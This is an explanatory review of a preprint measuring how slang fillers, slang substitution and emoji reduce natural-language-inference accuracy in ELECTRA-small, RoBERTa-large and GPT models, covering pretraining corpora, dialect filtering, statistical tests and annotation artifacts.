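Pretraining uses far more text, so it is more likely to include rare words. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. Wikipedia is formal, but the books include novels, which contain dialogue. The *ELECTRA* paper used the same text for its small model. Aluguvelly doesn't specify which released copy of ELECTRA-small the preprint used, and copies can differ in their pretraining text.

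Suppose, for illustration, that a slang word occurs once in every ten million words. BERT's pretraining text would contain it about 330 times. SNLI's training hypotheses, which total only about 4.6 million words, would more likely than not lack it.

Liu and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa on about 160 gigabytes of text, including about 16 from BERT's sources. News articles from September 2016 to February 2019 account for 76 gigabytes, OpenWebText for 38, and a collection of story-like web pages for 31. Aluguvelly suggests that this larger corpus contained more informal text, which would fit RoBERTa's smaller losses on fillers.

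OpenWebText's makers used Reddit to choose web pages, collecting those that users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. They didn't collect the comments on those posts. If a hundred people argued in the comments about a linked newspaper article, the corpus gained only the article. It may therefore contain less internet slang than readers would expect from a corpus built using Reddit.

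### How much African American English is in pretraining text?

Much current slang comes from African American English (AAE), so the amount of AAE in a corpus roughly indicates how much of this slang a model could have been trained on. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated the amount of AAE in 12 mainly English corpora. They analysed eight in full and 250-gigabyte samples of the four largest. They used a classifier that earlier researchers had fitted to Twitter posts to estimate how closely each document matched several varieties of English, and counted a document as AAE if that was the most probable variety.

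| Corpus | Documents analysed | Documents counted as AAE | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 395 million | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
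| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 238 million | 317,178 | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 105 million | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 176 million | 684,099 | 0.18% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 38 million | 10,470 | 0.03% |

C4 appears twice because Deas and colleagues analysed it with and without one of its filters. The printed counts for Olmo-mix and RedPajama-v2 imply shares of about 0.13% and 0.39%, which don't match the printed percentages, so at least one number in each of those rows must be wrong. Even with the higher figures, every corpus has a share below 0.5%. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, has the lowest.

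The OpenWebText row matters most for RoBERTa, which was pretrained partly on that corpus. The 2,684 documents counted in that row are about one in 3,000 of the documents in OpenWebText.

These estimates depend on a classifier that made many mistakes. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics to check 1,054 texts from C4. The classifier was least reliable when it was most confident. The annotators found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts to which it gave a probability of AAE between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

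Weighting each probability band by its size gives an average of about 42%. If that average applied to all the documents counted in C4, the share would fall from 0.07% to about 0.03%. But the bands cover only about a fifth of those documents, and the check doesn't show how much AAE the classifier missed, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Some of the text that does contain AAE features doesn't reflect how people talk. About 12% of the documents counted as AAE in C4 share a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators also judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features were probably not written by native speakers. Most of these didn't seem to have a human author, and others came from company accounts imitating AAE, including one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below." A model could learn from such text that a slang word exists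 without seeing how people use it in conversation.

AAE is also an imperfect stand-in for slang. The 17 features that Deas and colleagues tracked in C4 are mostly grammatical, such as the "be" in "He be driving", which describes a habit. A document can be full of them without containing "no cap", and many people who write "no cap" don't speak AAE. The study is evidence that this kind of informal writing is scarce in pretraining text, but it can't show how often any of the nine fillers appear there.

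### How filters remove informal writing

C4's makers discarded every page that contained a word on a blocklist of offensive words, however harmless the rest of the page was. Deas and colleagues found that this reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but removed about 37% of the documents counted as AAE. All the grammatical features they tracked also became less frequent.

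A blocklist can remove text containing "deadass" even if the word isn't on the list. A forum thread in which people write "deadass" is more likely than an encyclopedia article to contain a swear word, in which case the blocklist removes the whole thread.

Quality filters instead give each document a score and remove those that score badly. Some are classifiers that learn to separate a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. Others use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a small language model. For a document $d$ with $N$ words,

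$$\mathrm{PPL}(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(w_i \mid \text{preceding words})\right)$$

where $q$ is the probability the model gives to each word. If the model learned from Wikipedia, slang gets a low probability and raises the perplexity. Replacing one word with another that is a thousand times less probable doubles the perplexity of a ten-word message, if nothing else changes. In a thousand-word article, the same replacement raises it by less than 1%. A perplexity filter therefore penalises slang much more in short messages.

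Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and large language models that rate text. They ran the filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents that the Twitter-based classifier had matched to African American English (AAE) or White mainstream English with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the AAE documents. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so a formal reference text doesn't always lead to this bias.

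The classifier's mistakes also weaken this result. In C4, the annotators found features of African American English (AAE) in fewer than a third of the texts to which the classifier gave an AAE probability above 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may have removed lists of search terms and artists' names as well as AAE.

A second experiment tested the filters on AAE from transcripts of spoken dialogue, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the tweets or lyrics. Deas and colleagues note that the transcripts are unlikely to contain vocabulary typical of lyrics and social media. This suggests that slang words may do more than AAE grammar to make the filters reject a text, although the texts also differed greatly in length.

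These filters matter more for later language models than for ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa, the two in Aluguvelly's main tests, because neither BERT's sources nor OpenWebText came from C4. For those two models, the choice of sources probably mattered more. The two kinds of selection are related, though, since the filter for Google's PaLM model used Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as its examples of good text, and all three were in RoBERTa's pretraining data.

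### Words that spread after collection ended

A corpus can't contain words that came into use after its collection ended. RoBERTa's news articles end in February 2019, so they don't include a word that first appeared in 2022, however much informal writing they contain. Training the model longer on the same text wouldn't teach it that word.

This doesn't explain the errors on the better-documented fillers in Aluguvelly's list. "Deadass", "no cap" and "lowkey" were all in use by 2015, before the earliest of RoBERTa's news articles. They could have appeared in the models' training data, though probably not often.

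Old words with new slang meanings cause a different problem, because the corpus contains them with their earlier meanings. Wikipedia, novels and news articles have plenty of examples of "cap" as a hat or a limit and of "bet" as a wager, so these words seem well covered even when their slang meanings are missing.

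## How much accuracy is lost when a slang word is added?

Adding fillers lowers accuracy far more than substituting slang does. On SNLI, Aluguvelly found that adding one filler to every hypothesis lowered ELECTRA-small's accuracy from 89.07% to 80.19% and RoBERTa-large's from 93.12% to 89.77%. Replacing standard words with slang never lowered either model's accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points.

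### How the test works

Aluguvelly fine-tuned each model separately on SNLI and on MultiNLI, making three passes through the training pairs without adding slang to them. A program then made four edited copies each of SNLI's validation set (9,842 pairs) and MultiNLI's matched set (9,815 pairs), neither of which the models had trained on. In the first copy, it substituted slang from a fixed lookup table into both sentences of the pairs. In the second, it replaced common nouns and verbs in both sentences with emoji. In the third, it added one of the nine fillers, chosen at random, to the end of each hypothesis. The fourth combined all three edits.

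Aluguvelly made these copies once, before training any model, so every model was tested on the same pairs. Aluguvelly also tested two OpenAI chat models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, on these pairs without fine-tuning either model. Both were prompted to give the label in one word.

The original label still counts as correct after the edit. Naik and colleagues write the score for this kind of test, for an added phrase $a$, as

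$$\mathrm{Adv}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\{f(p_i, h_i, a) = c_i\}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test pairs, $f(p_i, h_i, a)$ is the model's answer to pair $i$ with the phrase $a$ added, and $c_i$ is the pair's original label. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the answer matches that label and 0 otherwise, so the score is accuracy against the original labels. Aluguvelly's filler accuracies use the same formula, except that $a$ varies from pair to pair.

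### The accuracies

All figures in this table are percentages, except for the last column, which gives the loss from fillers in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Clean text | Slang substitution | Filler | Emoji | All three edits | Loss from filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI | 89.07 | 87.97 | 80.19 | 80.93 | 75.88 | 8.88 |
| ELECTRA-small, MultiNLI | 81.51 | 80.83 | 75.54 | 80.97 | 76.11 | 5.97 |
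| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 93.12 | 92.80 | 89.77 | 85.12 | 82.14 | 3.35 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 90.55 | 90.06 | 87.57 | 89.80 | 87.99 | 2.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SNLI | 87.90 | 87.33 | 86.26 | 83.01 | 81.59 | 1.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MultiNLI | 82.55 | 82.55 | 81.85 | 82.36 | 81.53 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, SNLI | 66.65 | 66.22 | 63.55 | 62.99 | 61.54 | 3.10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MultiNLI | 65.57 | 65.35 | 64.16 | 65.21 | 64.55 | 1.41 |

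Adding fillers lowered ELECTRA's accuracy on SNLI by nine points from 89%. This nearly doubled its errors, from about one pair in nine to about one in five. RoBERTa's errors rose from about one in fifteen to about one in ten.

The fillers also reversed the ranking of ELECTRA and GPT-4o-mini. ELECTRA scored a little over one point higher on clean SNLI text but six points lower when the hypotheses ended in slang. RoBERTa scored higher than GPT-4o-mini in both conditions.

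On MultiNLI, fillers lowered accuracy more than either of the other single edits for all four models. Emoji lowered ELECTRA's accuracy by about eight points on SNLI but only half a point on MultiNLI, where fillers still lowered it by six. The preprint's discussion gives emoji and fillers similar weight as the "main sources of failure", which fits the SNLI results much better than the MultiNLI results.

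Both fine-tuned models lost less accuracy to fillers on MultiNLI than on SNLI. Training on the "uh" and "you know" in MultiNLI's phone calls may have helped them ignore fillers. But the difference is tiny for RoBERTa (2.98 on MultiNLI against 3.35 on SNLI), and each model was tested only on validation pairs from the dataset it was trained on, so both the training data and the test pairs changed. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo also lost less on MultiNLI, although their fine-tuning did not differ between the two datasets, so the MultiNLI pairs may be less sensitive to fillers. Testing the SNLI-trained ELECTRA on MultiNLI pairs would help separate the two explanations.

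ELECTRA, RoBERTa and GPT-3.5-turbo all scored slightly higher on the MultiNLI copy with all three edits than on the copy with fillers alone, though extra emoji and slang shouldn't help. If the program drew the fillers afresh for the combined copy, the new ones may have happened to hurt accuracy less. Or emoji may push some answers away from contradiction and so cancel part of the fillers' effect. Aluguvelly doesn't discuss the result, and a gap of half a point between two copies with fillers isn't worth interpreting.

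### Could chance explain the losses?

Aluguvelly's preprint uses McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of answers to the same questions, on pairs of models and pairs of repairs. It does not use the test on one model's answers with and without fillers, which is the comparison that matters most here. The published accuracies are enough to make most of that comparison.

Let $b$ be the number of pairs that a model got right on clean text and wrong with a filler, and $c$ the number for which the reverse happened. Pairs that it got right both times, or wrong both times, don't count. The test statistic is

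$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

If fillers were as likely to fix an answer as to spoil one, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

For ELECTRA on SNLI, the net loss $b - c$ is about 874 pairs. Aluguvelly doesn't give $b + c$, but it can't be larger than the total number of errors in the two conditions, which is $1{,}076 + 1{,}950 = 3{,}026$. The statistic is therefore at least $873^2 / 3{,}026 \approx 252$, so chance is very unlikely to explain the loss. The same worst-case calculation gives at least 64 for RoBERTa and 10 for GPT-4o-mini on SNLI. For GPT-4o-mini on MultiNLI, where the loss was only 0.70 pp, the statistic could be as low as 1.3, so this calculation can't rule out chance.

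The accuracy losses from slang substitution are closer to the threshold for statistical significance. ELECTRA loses 1.1 percentage points on SNLI, which gives a test statistic of at least 5.1, so the effect is probably real but small. RoBERTa loses 0.32 points, or about 32 pairs, and its statistic could be anywhere from 0.7 to 30, depending on how many answers changed in each direction.

The margins of error that Aluguvelly prints, ±0.3 to ±0.5 pp at 95% confidence, look too narrow. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs, the usual approximation is

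$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.8019$ and $n = 9{,}842$, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.8 pp, and across the whole table the margins range from ±0.5 to nearly ±1.0 pp. Without the factor of 1.96, the range is about ±0.3 to ±0.5 pp, so the preprint may have mislabeled standard errors. The accuracy losses of ELECTRA and RoBERTa on fillers hold even with the wider margins.

These calculations don't cover variation between training runs. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two copies of ELECTRA with the same clean accuracy might lose different amounts of accuracy when "deadass" is added. Aluguvelly gives one accuracy for each cell and doesn't report repeated training runs, so the 8.88 points apply to one copy of the model.

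### Why slang substitution does so little harm

Aluguvelly argues that most slang words in the lookup table are in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the model receives them without losing information. The preprint's token counts make that hard to accept as the reason substitution lowers accuracy less than fillers do. Neither edit produces any [UNK] tokens in ELECTRA's input, and RoBERTa's tokenizer splits the substituted text more than the text with fillers. The average number of pieces per word rises from 1.153 to 1.192 with substitution, but only to 1.174 with fillers. If tokenization were the main problem, substitution should lower accuracy more than fillers.

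The placement of the slang is a better candidate. The lookup table applies to both sentences, so if "friend" appears in the premise and the hypothesis, it becomes "homie" in both. A model can then match the two words without having learned what "homie" means. Only some pairs require the meaning. If the premise mentions a "homie" and the hypothesis a "person", the model must have learned that a homie is a person.

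A filler, by contrast, always adds words to the hypothesis that are not in the premise. All three words of "boys play football" occur in the football premise from the start of the preprint's error analysis. With "deadass" at the end, three out of four do, and with "no cap", three out of five. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) points out that Naik and colleagues' phrase "and true is true" also reduces the overlap between the sentences. NLI models tend to treat high overlap as a sign of entailment, so a drop in overlap could lead them to wrong answers even if the new words were familiar.

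Overlap can't fully explain the difference, though, because the emoji edit also applies to both sentences. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps different emoji distinct, so the model could match one football emoji with another just as it could match "homie" with "homie". Its accuracy on SNLI still fell by eight points. The emoji edit replaced an average of 3.2 words per pair, and the loss probably depends on how many words change and how well the model already handles their replacements. It probably handles "gonna" and "pic" better because they are old, common informal words.

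There is also a duller possibility. The program put a filler in every pair, but it could substitute slang only where a sentence contained a word or phrase from the table. A caption about two dogs in a field might contain none, in which case the "edited" pair is identical to the original and the model must give the same answer. If $s$ is the share of pairs that actually changed, the loss over the whole set is

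$$L_{\text{all}} = s \times L_{\text{changed}}$$

ELECTRA's $L_{\text{all}}$ for substitution on SNLI is 1.10 pp. If substitution changed every pair, the loss per changed pair is also 1.10 pp, but if it changed only a fifth of them, the loss is 5.5 pp. If it changed about one pair in eight, it would reduce accuracy on the changed pairs as much as a filler does.

Aluguvelly doesn't report $s$. The preprint describes the table as covering "roughly 35% of SNLI vocabulary", but it isn't clear what that means. The equivalent figure for emoji is 40%, which matches neither the share of pairs that the emoji edit changed (at least 93.6%) nor the share of words it changed in those pairs (about 14%). *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole and colleagues, 2021) does report the share of sentences that each of its edits altered in tests. It describes a toolkit with 117 kinds of automatic edit, including some for slang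 and filler words.

RoBERTa's token counts allow a rough guess at the share of pairs that substitution changed. An SNLI pair has about 22 words, so a rise of 0.039 pieces per word is nearly one extra piece per pair on average. If only one pair in eight had changed, each changed pair would need about seven extra pieces, far more than a "homie" or a "gonna" would add. The true share is therefore probably well above one in eight, and a filler probably does more harm than a substitution in the pairs where each occurs, though how much more is unknown.

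Fillers also differ from substitutions in three ways that the experiment can't separate, since they are added rather than swapped in, appear only in the hypothesis, and come from a different set of slang words. Aluguvelly could have tested these differences one at a time, for example by substituting slang only in the hypothesis or by adding "no cap" to both sentences. The most useful missing control is a standard English filler. If ELECTRA lost nine points when hypotheses ended in "honestly" or "seriously", the problem would be sentence-final comments in general and would have little to do with slang.

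Earlier tests have varied the position of added text without isolating its effect. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) adds "and true is true" once to the end of each hypothesis in one set and five times to each premise in another, so the number of copies changes along with the position.

### What the wrong answers look like

Aluguvelly gives a confusion table for ELECTRA on SNLI with fillers. Each row takes all the pairs with one correct label and divides them by the model's answer:

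| Correct label | Model answers entailment | Model answers neutral | Model answers contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| Neutral | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| Contradiction | 2% | 5% | 93% |

The three labels are about equally common in the validation set, so the overall accuracy should be close to the average of the table's percentages of correct answers. That average is $(71 + 77 + 93)/3 \approx 80.3$, which agrees with the reported accuracy of 80.19% and is slight evidence that the preprint recorded its results correctly.

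With classes of equal size, an unbiased model would predict "contradiction" about a third of the time. ELECTRA did so about 41% of the time, since $(14 + 17 + 93)/3 \approx 41$. It predicted "neutral" about 32% of the time and "entailment" about 26%. A little over half of its wrong predictions, roughly 1,000 pairs, were "contradiction".

A model that answers "contradiction" more readily will get more of the real contradictions right but make more mistakes in the other two rows, so the 93% in the bottom row is not evidence of robustness. When ELECTRA answered "entailment", it was right about 90% of the time ($71/79$), but when it answered "contradiction", it was right only about 75% of the time ($93/124$). A fact-checking system built on this model would rarely accept a false claim that ends in "no cap", but it would reject nearly three in ten of the true ones.

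Aluguvelly describes these errors in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the fillers push predictions towards contradiction, as the table shows. The error analysis later describes a "label collapse", in which unfamiliar tokens make the model default to neutral, but the table gives this claim very little support. The model answered "neutral" about as often as neutral was the correct label, and wrong "neutral" answers outnumbered wrong "contradiction" answers only among true entailments, by 15% to 14%.

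Without a matching table for clean text, we can't tell how many of the contradiction errors were there before the fillers were added. Some must have been, because ELECTRA was already wrong on about 11% of clean pairs. In principle, nearly all of those errors could have been false contradictions, in which case the fillers would have added mostly other kinds of mistake. That is unlikely, because the model doesn't lean towards contradiction on every kind of edited text. It answered "contradiction" about 30% of the time on the emoji copy of the same pairs, though the emoji could themselves have pushed answers away from contradiction.

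The published figures show that most of the loss came from pairs whose correct label was entailment or neutral. On clean text, the accuracies for the three labels must add up to about 267 points ($3 \times 89.07$). With fillers they add up to 241, a fall of about 26. Even if ELECTRA had labelled every clean contradiction correctly, its accuracy on contradictions could have fallen by only 7 points. The other two labels therefore account for at least 19 points of the fall, and more if ELECTRA mislabelled any clean contradictions.

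### How far the figures carry over to real messages

The loss of 8.88 points is an average over nine fillers, which appear about equally often:

$$L = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{a=1}^{9} L_a$$

Very different losses per filler can produce the same average. All nine fillers might lower accuracy by about nine points each. Or, to use invented numbers, one filler might lower it by 40 points and the other eight by only 5 each, which also averages 8.9. The conclusion would then be mainly about one phrase. "No cap" would be an obvious candidate because it contains the word "no". Aluguvelly could tell the two cases apart just by sorting the existing answers by filler.

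Aluguvelly suggests that the losses are "probably an upper bound" for a working system, because real users don't put slang in every message. This is reasonable for average accuracy. If one hypothesis in twenty ended in a filler and the rest were clean, ELECTRA's overall loss would be about 0.4 points. But people who write this way would still get worse service on each such message, which an average over all users would hide. The loss might also exceed 8.88 points on real messages that contain two fillers, or a filler and an emoji. With all three edits together, ELECTRA lost 13 points on SNLI.

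Some fillers sit unnaturally at the end of flat descriptions, which could bias the result in either direction. Naik and colleagues similarly worry that their own added phrases might make the task harder for people as well as for models. Nobody has measured how well people do on Aluguvelly's edited pairs. If readers who know the slang also lost two or three points, the model's loss beyond theirs would be smaller than nine points.

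All of these results come from one preprint by one author, and no other group appears to have published a replication. In the closest earlier measurement, Dhole and colleagues found that edits to individual words lowered RoBERTa-large's score by 4.4 on average. That result can't serve as a replication because the average combines slang with many other kinds of edit, and because on MultiNLI their toolkit changes only the premises, while Aluguvelly put every filler in the hypothesis.

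## Why does a filler word push the model towards "contradiction"?

ELECTRA-small gets more pairs wrong when a filler ends the hypothesis, and its wrong answers tend to be "contradiction". Aluguvelly offers one explanation for this pattern, but at least three others fit the published figures.

Aluguvelly blames unfamiliarity. The training pairs don't use "deadass" as a filler, so the model supposedly treats it as a content word that adds a fact to the sentence. This predicts that slang does more harm than words the model knows, but it doesn't directly predict the lean toward "contradiction". Aluguvelly writes that the fillers carry "contradiction-like inferential weight", which describes the lean without explaining it. SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe one scene might explain it, because a hypothesis that mentions something absent from the premise can then look false when it is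 only unconfirmed.

Another possibility is that the tokenizer splits "deadass" so that the encoder receives the word "dead". Boys who are playing football aren't dead, so "contradiction" would be a sensible label for that input. If so, "deadass" should cause far more errors than "tbh".

The cause could also be an annotation artifact, an accidental link between a word and a label that comes from how people wrote the dataset. "No" is a well-known example, because workers often used it to write false hypotheses. If this is the cause, "no cap" should push the model towards "contradiction" more than the other eight fillers do, whatever the premise describes.

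Finally, the filler may lower accuracy just because nothing in the premise matches it. If so, any added word would have the same effect, whether or not it was slang. These explanations are compatible, and different ones could be right for different fillers.

### How a filler can change the answer

Suppose a model scores the football pair 2.0 for entailment, 1.0 for neutral and 0.5 for contradiction. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the model answers entailment. If a filler word adds 2 to the contradiction score, the probabilities become about 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55, and the answer changes to contradiction.

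In general, adding $d$ to the contradiction score multiplies the odds of contradiction by $e^d$:

$$\frac{p'_C}{1-p'_C} = e^{d}\,\frac{p_C}{1-p_C}$$

With $d = 2$, the odds increase by a factor of about 7.4. The answer changes only if $d$ is larger than the gap between the highest score and the contradiction score, which is 1.5 here. The same filler can therefore change the model's answer for a pair with a small gap but not for one with a large gap.

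When the correct label is "contradiction", this push can't make a right prediction wrong. If the scores are 0.5 for entailment, 1.0 for neutral and 2.0 for contradiction, adding 2 to the contradiction score raises the probability of contradiction from 0.63 to 0.93. The push can even correct a mistake if the model had narrowly preferred neutral. This fits the 93% accuracy that ELECTRA kept on contradictions with fillers.

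But a filler could instead lower the entailment score, because the hypothesis now matches the premise less well. If the entailment score in the football example falls from 2.0 to 0.8, the probabilities become 0.34 for entailment, 0.41 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction, and the answer changes to neutral. The model would still label true contradictions correctly, since lowering the entailment score can't make contradiction less likely. Its high accuracy on them therefore fits both explanations.

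Neutral pairs are a better test of whether a filler pushes the model towards "contradiction". If the model already answers "neutral", lowering the entailment score doesn't change its answer. The answer can change to "contradiction" only if the contradiction score rises relative to the neutral score. With fillers, ELECTRA labelled 17% of neutral pairs as contradictions, but Aluguvelly doesn't report the rate for clean text.

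### A random familiar word does almost as much damage

The nearest substitute comes from Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*. They also fine-tuned ELECTRA-small on SNLI for three passes, and their model scored 88.98% on the validation set, compared with 89.07% for Aluguvelly's. They then added one word to the front of each hypothesis. In one test, they drew the words at random from SNLI's vocabulary, without favouring words linked to any label. In the other, they used "triggers", words that a search program selected because they push a model towards a wrong label.

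The figures below are percentages of the pairs with each correct label.

| Correct label | Added word | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 90.23 | 7.65 | 2.11 |
| Entailment | Random | 71.20 | 21.85 | 6.95 |
| Entailment | Trigger | 25.78 | 32.93 | 41.29 |
| Neutral | None | 7.33 | 86.70 | 5.97 |
| Neutral | Random | 5.97 | 83.98 | 10.05 |
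| Neutral | Trigger | 0.63 | 25.76 | 73.61 |
| Contradiction | None | 1.31 | 7.63 | 91.06 |
| Contradiction | Random | 1.41 | 7.03 | 91.57 |
| Contradiction | Trigger | 0.60 | 15.76 | 83.63 |

In Verma and Agarwal's tests, a random word lowered the average accuracy across the three labels by about seven points, from 89.3% to 82.3%. They describe this effect as minimal, which is true only in comparison with the triggers. Aluguvelly's fillers lowered accuracy by nine points, and most of that loss might have happened with any extra word.

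Accuracy on entailments was about 71% with either a random word or a slang filler. But with a random word, ELECTRA misread entailments as neutral three times as often as it misread them as contradictions, while with a filler the two mistakes were almost equally common. Fillers also lowered accuracy on neutral pairs more, to 77%, compared with 84% for a random word.

The lean towards contradiction therefore seems to have two parts. On entailments, the rate of false contradictions was 2% on clean text, 7% with a random word and 14% with a filler. On neutral pairs, it was 6%, 10% and 17%. A random word produces part of the rise, and a filler adds about seven points more in both cases. An explanation specific to slang has to account for those seven points.

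This comparison is rough. The two experiments used different copies of the model, and Verma and Agarwal put their words at the start of the hypothesis, while Aluguvelly put fillers at the end. Verma and Agarwal's random words also include "diners", "hands" and "road". A reader might take "diners" as part of the claim, so some of the changed answers may not be mistakes.

It is easier to see why any added word would hurt entailments. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, but only 0.2% of neutral and contradicting hypotheses do. The labels are about equally common, so a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words is an entailment about 96% of the time:

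$$\frac{8.8}{8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2} \approx 0.96$$

"Boys play football" is such a hypothesis, but it loses this almost certain sign of entailment if someone adds "deadass", "honestly" or "Tuesday".

An added word also makes the hypothesis longer. In SNLI, workers often wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise, and wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a detail. As a result, 60% of entailments have seven tokens or fewer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. A model that has learned this pattern would move towards neutral when a hypothesis gets longer. This fits the mistakes after random words better than those after slang.

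### Standard English phrases fail too

In the best-known test of added text, Naik and colleagues began by examining 100 of a strong model's errors from each of MultiNLI's two development sets. They attributed 29% of the errors in the matched set to misleading word overlap and 13% to negation words such as "no" and "not", which had led the model to label neutral or entailed pairs as contradictions.

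They then built tests to isolate these causes. Ending the hypothesis with "and true is true" only reduces its overlap with the premise, while "and false is not true" also adds a negation word. Neither ending changes the correct label.

Naik and colleagues ran the tests on six models that read each sentence separately before comparing them. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo later ran them on three large transformers, the same kind of network as ELECTRA. The table gives percent accuracy on the matched set.

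| Model | Clean text | Hypothesis + "and true is true" | Hypothesis + "and false is not true" | Premise + "and true is true" five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's encoder | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Chen and colleagues' encoder | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
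| Bag-of-words baseline | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 |

Nie and Bansal's encoder had the highest clean accuracy of the first six models, but adding "and true is true" lowered its accuracy by 27 points. People coped much better. Naik and colleagues asked three annotators to label edited pairs, and the annotators' labels matched the original ones 91% of the time. Naik and colleagues report no such check for "and false is not true".

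These phrases contain only ordinary English words, so a model can fail without encountering an unfamiliar one. They even lowered scores more than slang did. RoBERTa lost about 26 points with "and true is true", compared with three points when Aluguvelly added slang to MultiNLI hypotheses.

Unfamiliarity could still explain these results, because neither experiment tests a natural comment in standard English. The words in "and true is true" are familiar, but nobody writes the phrase. It is also a whole clause, whereas "deadass" is one word. Verma and Agarwal used single random words, which avoids the difference in length, but "diners" at the front of a caption is just as strange.

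The stress tests also don't show the lean towards contradiction. Naik and colleagues found that "and true is true" increased the share of errors that were false neutrals in all six models, for example from 34.7% to 86.3% in InferSent. They expected "and false is not true" to produce false contradictions, because it contains "not". It lowered accuracy further in all six models, but it increased false neutrals instead of false contradictions.

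When "and false is not true" was added, Aspillaga and colleagues report that 93% of BERT's errors and 91% of XLNet's were entailments misread as neutral. But they report that 85% of RoBERTa's errors were neutral pairs misread as entailments. The explanations don't easily account for the RoBERTa result, since words missing from the premise should make entailment less likely. Mixing up the two labels in the analysis would produce the same figure, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check whether this happened.

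In the same paper, adding "and true is true" once to the hypothesis lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose with each further repetition and almost returned to its level on the unaltered sentences. This suggests that lost overlap between the premise and hypothesis isn't the whole problem, since adding the phrase five times should then have lowered accuracy more than adding it once. Perhaps the repeated phrase is easier to recognise as padding.

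For the transformers, five copies of the phrase in the premise lowered scores by less than three points, whereas one copy in the hypothesis lowered them by at least 18. This makes sense for NLI, because a premise can contain information that the hypothesis doesn't mention. Aluguvelly put every filler in the hypothesis, the more sensitive of the two sentences.

### "No" as a clue to the label

If mismatched words mostly produce false neutrals, something else may produce the extra contradictions. The word "no" is an obvious suspect.

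Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They trained a simple one on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses, without the premises needed to judge whether a hypothesis was true. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's matched set, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

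The clues come from the workers' habits. To write a false caption quickly, a worker could negate something in the premise, say that an active person was sleeping, or replace a dog with a cat. Gururangan and colleagues measured the link between a word and a label with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(c)$ is how common the label $c$ is overall, and $p(c \mid w)$ is how common it is among hypotheses that contain the word $w$. PMI is zero if the word gives no information about the label and positive if the label is more common when the word is present.

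Verma and Agarwal report that when "no" appears in SNLI, the label is "contradiction" 83% of the time. About a third of all pairs are contradictions, so the PMI between "no" and that label is roughly $\log(0.83/0.33) \approx 0.9$. For "nobody", the share is 96% and the PMI is about 1.06. The highest possible PMI with three equally common labels is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

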